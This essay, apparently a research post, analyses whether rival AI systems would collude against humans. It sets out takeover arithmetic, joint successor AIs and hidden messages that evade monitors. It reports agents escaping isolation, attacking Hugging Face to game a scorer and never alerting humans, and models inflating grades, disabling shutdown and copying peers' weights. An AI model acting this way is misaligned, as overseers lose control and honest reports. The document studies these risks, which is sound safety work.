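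Language models may be able to cooperate by relying on something weaker than proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played by writing Python programs, some of which could parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information the programs need about each other. They gave each of eight simple programs a clue about which program it was facing. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the clue reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. They also varied caution, the probability that a program must assign to facing a suitable partner before it cooperates. Programs that earned more became more common over time.

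Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every stable outcome was mutual cheating when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population ended up cooperating completely. With caution at 0.5, the transparency threshold was only 0.14 when the clue concerned the opponent's behaviour and 0.07 when it concerned the structure of the opponent's code. Programs that insisted on certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

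These are toy programs, as Duclaux and colleagues stress, and the numbers don't show where a threshold would lie for language models. But the result supports Drexler's view that designers can prevent collusion by limiting what AI systems know about each other. It also suggests that a designer could loosen the limits several times without any visible effect and then lose control after one more small change. Tools that let humans see inside AI systems could create the same problem, since the systems might use them to see inside each other.

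### A jointly built successor

Two AI systems that agree to rob humans may still fear each other afterwards. Ruthenis describes a way around this, although he says he knows this argument less well than others. The systems would build a new AI system whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, and hand it all their resources. The new system would prevent conflict between them and pursue both sets of goals, so neither would have to trust the other to keep a promise forever.

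For a deal to build a shared successor to work, each AI system must be able to write down its own goals exactly and check that the successor has them. Ruthenis thinks that superintelligent systems probably could. Humans don't know how to do this with their own goals. An AI system that solved the problem could share the solution with humans, but adding them to the treaty would leave less for the other parties. If humans demanded the solution, the system could give them a false one, and they would have no way to tell.

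Building such a successor is an obvious opportunity for sabotage, as Assadi pointed out. Ruthenis accepts that this might be difficult, but notes that humans sometimes manage to carry out international treaties and that cryptography might help. Building it while humans are watching would be even harder, so the systems might have to take over first and rely on the expectation that they could build it later.

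### Who negotiates faster?

Ruthenis thinks these arguments are plausible but unnecessary. He argues that powerful parties usually talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to weak ones, and each exchange is a chance to improve the deal for those taking part. For example, oligarchs who hate each other can still exploit the rest of their country together.

He illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation takes it home to consider. But it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. In one of those meetings, its negotiator gains an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the rival. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful.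 After a few such hints, the rival knows roughly what the tribe is planning. It makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense.

The two nations don't need to feel any loyalty to each other for the tribe to lose. It loses because they make every change to the deal without it present. This applies well to AI systems that can exchange thousands of messages while a human committee is arranging a meeting. One of Ruthenis's readers objected that real colonisers competed fiercely and that some peoples did much better than others by choosing the right ally. The story illustrates how the weak can lose, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

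Humans could try to block communication between AI systems, but the systems might get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text, for example in slightly odd phrasing that only another AI system would notice. An AI system assigned to look for hidden messages would have to read them, and Ruthenis asks what happens if the first message it finds is a convincing argument for joining the deal.

Another reader thought the idea of AI systems striking deals misunderstood how companies run software. A typical service handles each request with no memory of earlier ones. An AI system that spends a few milliseconds checking a patient's treatment plan, then starts afresh on the safety of a building, has no information about who is asking and no time to negotiate. This is close to Drexler's condition that each system should make a single decision with no history. The description fits a translation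 service well, but not agents that work on one project for hours and send each other messages about it.

### Why a rival might side with humans

People who expect AI systems to collude may underestimate how much the systems would distrust each other. If two AI systems want control over the same resources for different purposes, each is an obstacle to the other. Each can also ally with humans, and it need not prefer another AI system as a partner just because both are AI systems.

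AI systems with conflicting goals can still gain from working together. Suppose that humans are about to shut down two AI systems, and each system values controlling everything at 1 and controlling nothing at 0. If they overthrow the humans and toss a coin for control, each can expect ½, which is better than the 0 it would get from being shut down. They would refuse only if each thought the other's victory was as bad as its own would be good, because the coin toss would then be worth 0 to both, no better than shutdown. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could build two systems with exactly opposite goals, because nobody can specify the goals of a trained model that precisely.

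The threat of shutdown can therefore push rivals to cooperate. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, estimates how strong one system's motive to take control could be. Suppose the system gains 1 unit per period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each period. If it submits to human control, it can expect a total of about 50. If it takes control, it can expect 99 minus whatever it loses in the attempt. It therefore benefits from trying unless it would lose more than about 49. The model assumes that every attempt succeeds, which makes trying look much more attractive than it would be in reality.

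Saklakov doesn't extend the mathematics to several AI systems, but he describes two possible outcomes. The systems might cooperate against humans, or one might attack humans first to gain an advantage over its rivals. In the second case, rivalry itself would cause the attack, without any collusion.

Humans could openly reward an AI system that reports the others' plot, through courts that they want to preserve anyway. Conspirators have a harder time trusting each other's promises, because each one knows that the others are willing to lie and break the law. Successful revolutionaries often turn on each other for this reason. Only a few people with enough money would need to offer the reward, and it could be small if the AI system has modest wants.

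Humans have to judge whether an AI informer is telling the truth. If one AI system accuses another of hiding a flaw in software, and the accused blames the accuser, people who can't understand the software may not know which to believe. A system planning a takeover would have reason to choose methods that are hard to explain to humans. Some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as a system caught copying itself to an outside computer. Humans also have to make the informer an offer in time, and it is easy to imagine them failing.

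A more optimistic version of the argument assumes that some AI systems are partly aligned with humans, as most might be if developers get alignment roughly right. One such system might want people to be comfortable but care little for their freedom, while another might value their freedom but care little for their comfort. Both would still want people to stay alive. If the systems' faults differ, their shared values would be closer to human interests than either system's values alone. They could form a bloc based on those shared values, while the remaining systems would have only a temporary reason to work together. The reader who put this argument to Ruthenis compared the two blocs to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

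Another critic noted that the Second World War is a poor comparison, because the Soviet Union did much of the fighting on the Allied side and was not a democracy. The argument about AI systems doesn't depend on that comparison, but it does depend on the systems having different faults. If all the leading developers make the same mistake in training, the common ground among their systems will include that mistake. It also matters how friendly the winning bloc is. One participant in the 2022 discussion could still imagine the AI systems killing everyone and dividing up the universe, though he might now like a little of what they made with it. Even a bloc that keeps humans alive may leave them with no power.

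### A game with three players

Two rival AI systems could both gain from a deal to take humans' resources. Suppose systems A and B hold 40 units of resources each, and humans hold 20. Neither system will let the other take the human share alone, because it would then face a rival with 60. So they agree to take it together and split it equally. Each gets 10 units and uses up 2 in the seizure, for a net gain of 8, while humans lose all 20.

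But A and B might go to war afterwards. They might quarrel over the division, or each might trust the other less after seeing it rob someone, as Hanson's argument about property suggests. If a war would cost each of them 30 units, the deal pays only if

30 × (increase in the chance of war) < 8.

The seizure therefore benefits each system only if it raises the chance of war by less than about 27 percentage points. If the chance rises from 5 to 25 percent, each system loses an expected 6 units to the added risk and still comes out 2 ahead. If it rises from 5 to 35 percent, each loses an expected 9 units and would have been better off without the seizure.

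The threshold applies to the total risk over the whole future, so a small yearly risk can be enough to stop the deal. If the seizure adds a 3 percent chance of war every year, the total passes 27 percent in the eleventh year. A system that cares about the distant future therefore has more reason to refuse the deal than one that cares mostly about the near term. The threshold also drops if each extra unit of resources adds less to a system's satisfaction than the one before. If doubling its resources always adds the same amount of satisfaction, and there was no risk of war before, an increase of about 19 percentage points is enough.

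If war is less destructive, the seizure must raise the chance of war by more for that risk to deter the systems. If each system would lose 10 units in a war, the seizure would have to raise the chance of war by 80 points. If A and B can build a joint successor that rules out war between them, this protection disappears.

A could instead join the humans and attack B. Together they have 60 units against B's 40, but B can fight back much harder than the humans can. If A and B each lose 30 units in the war, as before, B has only 10 left to take. Even if the humans let A have all 10, A ends up 20 units worse off. A would gain more from this attack than from robbing the humans only if human help cut A's losses below 2 units.

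If a surprise attack disabled B without a fight, A and the humans could divide B's 40 units in proportion to what they already had. A would get almost 27 units, far more than the 8 it gets from robbing the humans. But the humans would be left with about 33 units to A's 67, and no rival AI system would remain to restrain A.

Humans would do better to pay A to defend them. B won't attack 60 units with 40, so A would rarely have to fight, and the humans could offer A more than the 8 units it would gain from the seizure. But B can also make a new offer.

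| Latest offer | A gains | B gains | Humans lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split the human share equally | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Humans pay A 9 units for protection | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B offers A 12 of the humans' 20 units | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Humans pay B 7 units for protection | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A offers B an equal split again | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Each offer is better than the last for both parties to the deal, yet the fifth is the same as the first. No division is stable, because two players could always do better by making a deal without the third. The outcome depends on who makes the last offer before somebody acts, and on which promises the others believe. If A and B can exchange a thousand offers in the time humans take to make one, they will probably make the last offer.

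Humans may have an advantage with promises, but they could waste it by handing over resources too early. If they give A its 9 units at the start, A can keep them and then join B in taking the remaining 11. Each system would get 5½ of those units and spend 2, for a total gain to A of 12½. Humans should therefore give A its share in instalments that stop if A betrays them, which means they need an income to draw on.

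Having more AI systems would help the humans if one informer were enough to stop a plot. Suppose that the humans hold 20 units, ten systems hold 8 each, and a joint seizure still costs 4 units in total. Each system would gain only 1.6 units, so the humans could pay one of them 2 units to expose the plot and keep 18. But if the other nine could go ahead anyway, they would have 72 units against the 28 held by the humans and the informer, and no system would risk taking the humans' payment.

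## What have AI systems done when they could check each other or join together?

Informing can stop a plot among AI systems only if at least one of them tells a human. In the best-documented test so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, investigators found no agent that did.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI used the benchmark ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

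Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of them noticed that other agents were using the same software repository, and on the evening of 8 July it left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July while dealing with a security problem. The next batch of agents set up two new boards within about a day of starting work, and the agent that started the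 larger one didn't know about the other.

Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task. Submitting the flag would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI was not checking how they got it. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of that search.

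### How they divided the work

Each agent had a limited budget for its run. The founder of the board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and far more budget left. This successor became the main coordinator of the early work, and METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often handed parts of their assignments to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and told the rest which part to take.

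Nobody had given the group any rules, so the agents made some up. An agent could veto a plan, claim ownership of a shared file, or ask the others to hold off. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. Another came up with the same idea five hours later, apparently independently, and this time it spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had done so by the end of 13 July.

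On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and within hours over 90 percent had joined. (This counts the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.) METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit.

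### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for example by trying to bring down the program it was supposed to hack. If the experiment failed, the agent couldn't restore the program and would almost certainly fail the test. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer.

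Many volunteers believed they had already lost, because they had seen a flag they hadn't earned and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget hesitated until others urged it on. It then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Simple arithmetic shows why recruiters sought out agents that were unlikely to pass. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and an experiment would make it fail but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, the agent gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain one in total. It will volunteer if it values another agent's success more than a fiftieth as much as its own. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing would have to value it more than half as much.

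The agents' loyalty to the group had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments planned an ambitious version for the end of its own run, but called it off after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours, until a third agent reminded it of its commitment. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents taking help while avoiding work for the others. It found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help only if the other would help in return.

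### Where coordination failed

The group did not coordinate smoothly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its files even though it had asked everyone to hold off. Agents confidently predicted when their systems would next restart, and were wrong. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, probably because they had all tried the same dangerous experiment on themselves.

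The rules sometimes worked well, though. When an agent that controlled a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when no one vetoed it. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

It is hard to tell how much this coordination helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined. But nothing inside the group ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

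### Did any of them object?

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

In the clearest example of one agent checking another, an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name on the board as the one that found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The agents could evidently restrain each other quickly, but they enforced the group's own standards, which allowed breaking into another company.

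A search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting humans, but no agent tried. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job. Others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

If each of 700 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of telling a human, the chance that at least one would have done so was 99.9 percent. The silence suggests either that the chance was much lower than 1 percent for every agent or that their decisions weren't independent. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model, so both are plausible. (The search may also have missed some attempts.)

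The investigation itself relied on one AI system to check others. Three people couldn't read all the material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although copies of that model made up most or all of the remaining 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then said the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had the board's approval. The investigators found no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

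By Drexler's six conditions, this group was about as prone to collusion as it could be. The agents were near-copies, they worked together for days, and they could see what the others had done and wanted. They understood messages terse enough to baffle outsiders, perhaps because the agents came from the same or similar models. The plot could also survive defectors, since one agent refused and it made no difference. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which is one of Drexler's safeguards, but they found a way around the isolation.

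The incident shows that copies will join together and keep quiet, but OpenAI never asked these agents to watch each other, so we can't tell from it how an AI system behaves when its job is to judge another one.

### Will an AI system fail another AI system?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) had eight models act as critics. Each model had to assess another AI agent, its "peer", or look after the files on which the peer was stored. Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, as well as DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

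There were six scenarios. In one, the critic had to grade a year of financial results from A to C under company guidelines. The results showed steady losses, so the right grade was C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, it marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. A third added a settings file in which the critic could turn off the shutdown. The fourth compared the critic's behavior when it thought humans were watching with its behavior when it thought they weren't. In the last two, the critic had to move or delete files on a server that was about to close. The files it should not have saved included the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

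The critic also learned how well it had worked with the peer before, from a company file, its instructions or its own stored memory. The trust score in the record was 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the peer.

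All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected a peer model from shutdown. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown, complied only when they expected to be monitored, or copied the peer's weights to another server. The highest reported rate was 99 percent. The models protected good colleagues most, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

### Loyalty, leniency or role-play?

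These scenarios are contrived. The critic finds little besides a failing colleague, a record of their friendship and a rule that will end the colleague's existence. In a novel, these facts would suggest that the critic is about to save its colleague, and language models have learned from many novels. A model might therefore save its peer because that is how the story usually goes, without wanting anything for the peer. This matters less than it may seem if the model has real permissions, because a shutdown switch it turned off while playing a part is still off. But it does make the rates a poor guide to ordinary work, where nobody sets out the situation so clearly.

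The rates are also unstable. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, found the same pattern in most scenarios, with models protecting better colleagues more. Its figures for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers couldn't reproduce their published numbers for Gemini 3 Flash either when they reran it in their own setup. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often and made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

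In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more often than larger ones, which hints that some of this behaviour comes from poor judgment and may fade as models improve. Kimi K2.5 is a counterexample, because in 99 percent of the cases where it misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

The most informative part of the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the score was low. Across the four models in this test, the critics protected humans about as much as they protected AI systems. This gives less reason to fear that AI systems are already loyal to their own kind, but it also suggests that they would make poor inspectors, because they are reluctant to fail anyone.

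In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 and found that mentioning a peer also changed how models responded to their own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 percent of runs when no peer was mentioned and in 43 percent when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2 to 83 percent. Some models secretly overrode the instructions, others refused on principle, and the rest complied.

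Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes told Potter and colleagues that shutting down the peer would be unethical, and declined the task. An open refusal is less of a problem for oversight than an undetected false grade, because the company knows about the refusal and can ask another system or a person instead.

Most of Drexler's conditions hardly apply here, because there was no deal. The peer did nothing and offered nothing, and one lenient critic was enough to save it. Repetition is the exception, because Drexler's safest critic makes a single decision without knowing the history, while these critics had a record of past cooperation and protected their peers more when that record was good. Hiding the record would probably help, as would hiding who did the work. But hiding the record might not remove the problem, which remained even with a trust score of 2.1.

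### Sellers that raise prices together

Rival sellers are in a similar position to the two AI systems that could split the humans' 20 units. They compete for customers, but they all gain at the customers' expense if prices rise together.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a market of four sellers, each of which pays 1 to supply a unit. If each seller sets the best price for itself given what the others charge, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they priced like a single monopolist, they would all charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it then earns 0.12 less per round than it did at 2.05, so two rounds of retaliation cost it more than it gained.

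Sellers that care about the future and expect retaliation can keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers in this market can protect themselves only by not buying. Fewer than 2 percent do so at the competitive price, compared with about 24 percent at the monopoly price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told language models to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. The models quickly raised prices above the competitive level. Innocuous-looking changes to the instructions greatly affected how far prices rose, and concern about price wars was part of the reason.

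A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, also provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### When collusion between sellers breaks down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that collusion is less robust than these results suggest, because earlier experiments mostly used identical sellers. They ran markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, and changed one thing at a time.

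| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient seller, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One seller with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and an older type of learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| The same, but the older program no longer adapts | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
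| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

An impatient seller weakens collusion because it takes the 0.14 now and ignores the 0.12 it will lose later. Its patient rival gains nothing by keeping its own price high alone. A seller with poor data can't tell when it has been undercut, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible. The older program, which learns prices by trial and error, could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal a higher price. Adding enough sellers also weakened collusion, although three sellers charged more than two. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

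Lee tested variety of developer, the kind of variety that matters most for a balance among AI systems. The four sellers ran on the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee tested all 11 combinations in which the sellers shared one model, split evenly between two, or each used a different one, with 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination. The sellers saw the prices of the last 20 rounds and could not communicate.

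When all four sellers in a market ran on the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist could make, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that too many customers stopped buying, not because they competed.

Mixing the models didn't reduce collusion overall. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini started with the highest price and pulled the others up. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals down. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling, so an erratic participant may do more to prevent collusion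 than an honest, predictable one.

The sellers did exploit each other within these arrangements. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that could collude, because its partners charged a few cents less and it seldom retaliated. Customers gained little from this rivalry, which was mostly over how much of their money each seller got.

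The two studies varied different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether variety weakens collusion. Keppo and colleagues weakened it by giving the sellers different aims or different information. Lee gave every seller the same instructions and the same kind of record, and changed only which company had built the model. One of Drexler's conditions for making collusion harder is that systems have different histories and conflicting goals. In these markets, the goals seem to matter more than the histories. AI systems from three companies may not check each other any better than systems from one company if all the systems are told to maximise profit.

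Drexler's other conditions fit the pricing results fairly well. Collusion faded as more sellers had to take part and when one seller's defection could ruin it. It also depended on sellers dealing with each other repeatedly and seeing each other's past prices. But limiting communication would not have helped, since the sellers could communicate only through their prices, which have to be public for the market to work.

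### Would real rivals behave the same way?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to compete. If one passed its test, the others were no worse off, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems that want the same land or data centres would cooperate. It is much stronger evidence about copies of one model. Hundreds of copies pursued a shared aim for days, and the few objections hardly slowed them down, which supports treating a model family as a single power in any balance.

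It isn't clear how far the incident generalises, even to other groups of copies. A researcher told the METR team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour. If so, developers might be able to train them differently. The team could not test this explanation because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved. The team's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The team notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

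The peer-preservation experiments have a similar gap, because the critics lost nothing by sparing their peers. A critic built by a competing company might gain from exposing a rival's faults. A better test would reward the critic for every real fault it found and give it an obvious way to report misconduct. Some of the Hugging Face agents thought of telling someone but gave up because they saw nobody to tell, so a reporting channel would be an easy addition to try.

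Pricing games come closest to real rivalry, because the sellers compete for the same customers. But the stakes are imaginary, the models' goals come from a few lines of instructions, and the largest mixed experiment used cheap models with little or no reasoning. Nobody knows whether more capable systems would cooperate as readily if they could keep what they gained.

Researchers have also used the same games to test what humans can do about collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which two sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash and could divide a market between them. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the sellers not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rule did. In Keppo and colleagues' market, however, GPT-5-mini did respond to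 such an instruction.

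## How have weaker peoples and states fared between rival great powers?

Critics of Hanson's argument often point to the colonial empires. One critic imagined a Native American leader telling his people that if they register as a nation and sign treaties, the laws Europeans use to keep the peace among themselves will protect them too. The leader would have been disastrously wrong, because European powers fought each other for centuries and still divided much of the world between them, often at the expense of peoples who had fought as their allies.

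Rivalry among the Spaniards did little for the Aztecs. In 1520 Hernán Cortés left their capital to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited most of its men. The next year he took the city with native allies who vastly outnumbered the Spaniards and feared the Aztecs more than they feared him.

A reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* thought the choice of ally mattered and gave the Cherokees as an example, because they did much better than the Susquehannocks or the Pequots. But the Cherokees eventually lost their land too.

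### Rules among the conquerors

European powers cooperated more in colonial conquest in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. The political scientist Kerry Goettlich shows in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) that competition for colonies caused 14 percent of the wars between European powers from 1715 to 1814, and none from 1815 to 1914. In the second period, European states fought 18 wars inside Europe, but none took land from another's established colonies. Meanwhile, they conquered most of Africa and much of Asia.

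Goettlich calls this an "etiquette of thieves". European governments believed they owed each other treaties, surveyed borders and negotiation because they regarded each other as civilised, but they did not think they owed these things to everyone. John Stuart Mill held that nothing done to a "barbarous people" could break the law of nations. In September 1898, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the Nile, which both countries claimed. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, suggested a whiskey and soda, and France eventually withdrew without a fight. About two weeks earlier, Kitchener's army had killed some 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman.

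The Ottoman Empire had the kind of protection that Hanson's critics imagined. In 1856 the great powers formally committed to its territorial integrity because the empire helped maintain the European balance of power. But they kept taking its lands in Africa and Europe, and in 1878, after its war with Russia, they negotiated much of the settlement without it.

Hanson expects the strong to doubt each other's promises if they rob the weak. But for a century, European powers robbed non-Europeans without coming to doubt each other's promises about colonial borders, because they shared an idea of who counted as an owner. Goettlich accepts that this arrangement would probably have failed if states with active colonial rivalries had gone to war with each other for other reasons, which none did until 1914.

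### Native nations between France and Britain

Before 1815, a weaker people could gain a good deal from Europeans who were willing to fight each other over colonies. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, made peace with the French at Montreal while renewing their ties with the English at Albany, and they stayed mostly neutral for the next half-century. Both empires courted them with guns, powder and cloth because they held the land between the Hudson River and the Great Lakes, traded furs, and had warriors neither empire wanted to face.

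Native nations could bargain with Britain and France because they could always turn to the other empire. They lost that option when Britain conquered Canada in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, then cut back gifts to them, including the gunpowder they needed for hunting. In the peace treaty of 1763, France gave Britain its claims to almost all the land east of the Mississippi, and no Native nation took part in the talks.

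Several nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country went to war that spring and captured eight British forts. Britain then forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians and resumed giving presents. The nations no longer had a rival power competing with Britain for their support, but they could still make conquest expensive. The ban did not stop the settlers for long. Britain also twice more made peace without its Native allies. In 1783 it ceded their lands to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them. In the talks to end the War of 1812, British negotiators demanded a Native buffer state in the Northwest, then dropped the demand to get a deal.

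### Poland, 1772–1795

The partitions of Poland are the closest match to the toy world in which three AI systems divide the humans' units and stay level with each other. By 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans, and Austria was alarmed enough that it might have gone to war. Frederick the Great of Prussia arranged for all three to take land from Poland–Lithuania instead, which preserved the balance between them at Poland's expense. Russia took 92,000 square kilometres with 1.3 million people, and Austria took 83,000 with 2.65 million. Prussia took only 36,000 with 580,000, but this joined two separate parts of its kingdom.

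Poland then did what a weak party is supposed to do and allied with one of the three powers, signing a mutual defence treaty with Prussia in March 1790. In 1791 it adopted a constitution that would have made it a stronger state. When Russia invaded in May 1792, Prussia refused to help, on the grounds that nobody had consulted it about the constitution. The next year Prussia joined Russia in a second partition, taking 58,000 square kilometres of Polish land while Russia took 250,000. The two powers forced the Polish parliament to ratify the loss, which gave it legal form. A third partition in 1795 took everything that was left, and there was no independent Poland again until 1918.

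Russia in effect outbid Poland for Prussia's support by offering Prussia Polish land, as one AI system outbids the humans in the earlier three-player game. The constitution probably made matters worse, because it was about to make Poland stronger and so gave its neighbours a reason to act quickly.

### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, never became a colony, though Britain took Burma on one side and France took Indochina on the other. It made a series of concessions to stay independent. In an 1855 treaty with Britain, it capped its import duties at 3 percent and let British consuls try British subjects. Other powers soon got similar terms. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong, which make up most of modern Laos. It ceded the provinces around Angkor to France in 1907 and its claims over four Malay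 states to Britain in 1909. It didn't recover full control of its tariffs and courts until the late 1930s.

In 1896 Britain and France promised each other to leave Siam's central river basin alone, because both preferred a gap between their territories to a shared border. Siam took no part in that negotiation, just as the Native nations had taken no part in the one in 1763. Elsewhere its government negotiated with some skill. It hired foreign advisers, including a leading Belgian expert on international law, and King Chulalongkorn toured the courts of Europe in 1897.

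Siam gave away land to stay independent, and much of it belonged to Lao, Khmer and Malay rulers who owed Siam tribute. Their peoples were weaker than Siam and had no say in the decision.

### Belgium's guarantee

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed its independence and permanent neutrality, and Belgium gave up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg in return. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain got each of them to promise again to respect Belgian neutrality, and both kept the promise.

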